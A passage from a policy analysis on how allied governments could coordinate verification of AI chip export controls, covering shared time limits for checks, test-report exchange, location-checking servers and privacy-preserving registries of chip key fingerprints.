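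| Acceptance of one another's test reports | Regulators and accreditation bodies | Enough of each report to trust its result | By insisting on a domestic laboratory |
| Joint landmark servers or registries | Host governments, chip makers and owners | Chip identities and locations, and perhaps users | By disconnecting its servers or keeping its data at home |

Governments could agree on what a check must achieve and leave the method to each country. The June draft already leaves the method open, but without agreed numbers, two regulators could keep arguing about whether their methods were equivalent. Suppose Malaysia inspected every chip twice a year, while the United States relied on weekly pings and allowed two weeks for repairs. Malaysia would discover a missing chip after three months on average and six at most, while the United States would discover it within three weeks. Both methods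 would meet a six-month limit, but only the pings would meet a 21-day limit. Governments would therefore mainly need to negotiate the time limit. Doing so would reveal few secrets, and the countries that agree could go ahead without the others.

A shared profile would settle what the chip itself has to do, so that a maker could build one version for every market. If it were a collaborative profile under the Common Criteria arrangement, members would accept certificates up to level 4. For the highest attack rating, the countries concerned would need a further agreement, perhaps based on EUCC. CSIS proposes that NIST lead a review of standards and feasibility with industry and allies before any mandate. Commerce could start sooner by inviting allied agencies to join the 210-day study in the June draft and using it to agree on a threat model.

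Accepting foreign test reports would avoid the most duplicate work, but a full report on a chip's defences may explain how to defeat them. A government that received one could pass it to its intelligence service. Regulators could exchange a shorter version that gives the firmware's fingerprint, the tests performed, and scores for how difficult the best attack was to find and to repeat. Only the laboratory and the chip's maker would hold the attack method. Each country could retest a few chips of its own choice to guard against a careless or dishonest laboratory.

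CSIS notes that the global network of trusted servers for checking chip locations does not yet exist and would need considerable international coordination. In most places no single government could block these checks, because a server in a neighbouring country can often take over. Places near China, such as Hanoi, are exceptions. A server in Bangkok could not by itself confirm that a chip was in Hanoi, because Bangkok is about 1,000 kilometres from Hanoi but only slightly more than 800 from the nearest part of China. If Vietnam refused to host a server, BIS could put one in the US embassy in Hanoi, but it would still depend on a Vietnamese network for a fast connection.

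A shared registry would be more sensitive than the servers, because it would show rivals and thieves where every large computing cluster is. Each country could instead keep its own list and share only a fingerprint of each chip's public key. If the same fingerprint were on Malaysia's and Germany's lists at the same time, somebody would probably have copied a key or failed to record a sale, and the two governments could investigate without seeing each other's lists. Fingerprints of serial numbers would be less safe, since anyone could compute them for every likely number and look for matches.

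Only stated outcomes and shared test reports look achievable in time for the first American rule, due around December 2027. A profile for the stronger mechanisms could follow, and joint servers could begin with two or three willing countries. BIS could, without negotiating, drop the condition in its January 2026 rule that a laboratory be headquartered in the United States, and accept any independent laboratory in an allied country that is accredited for the test.
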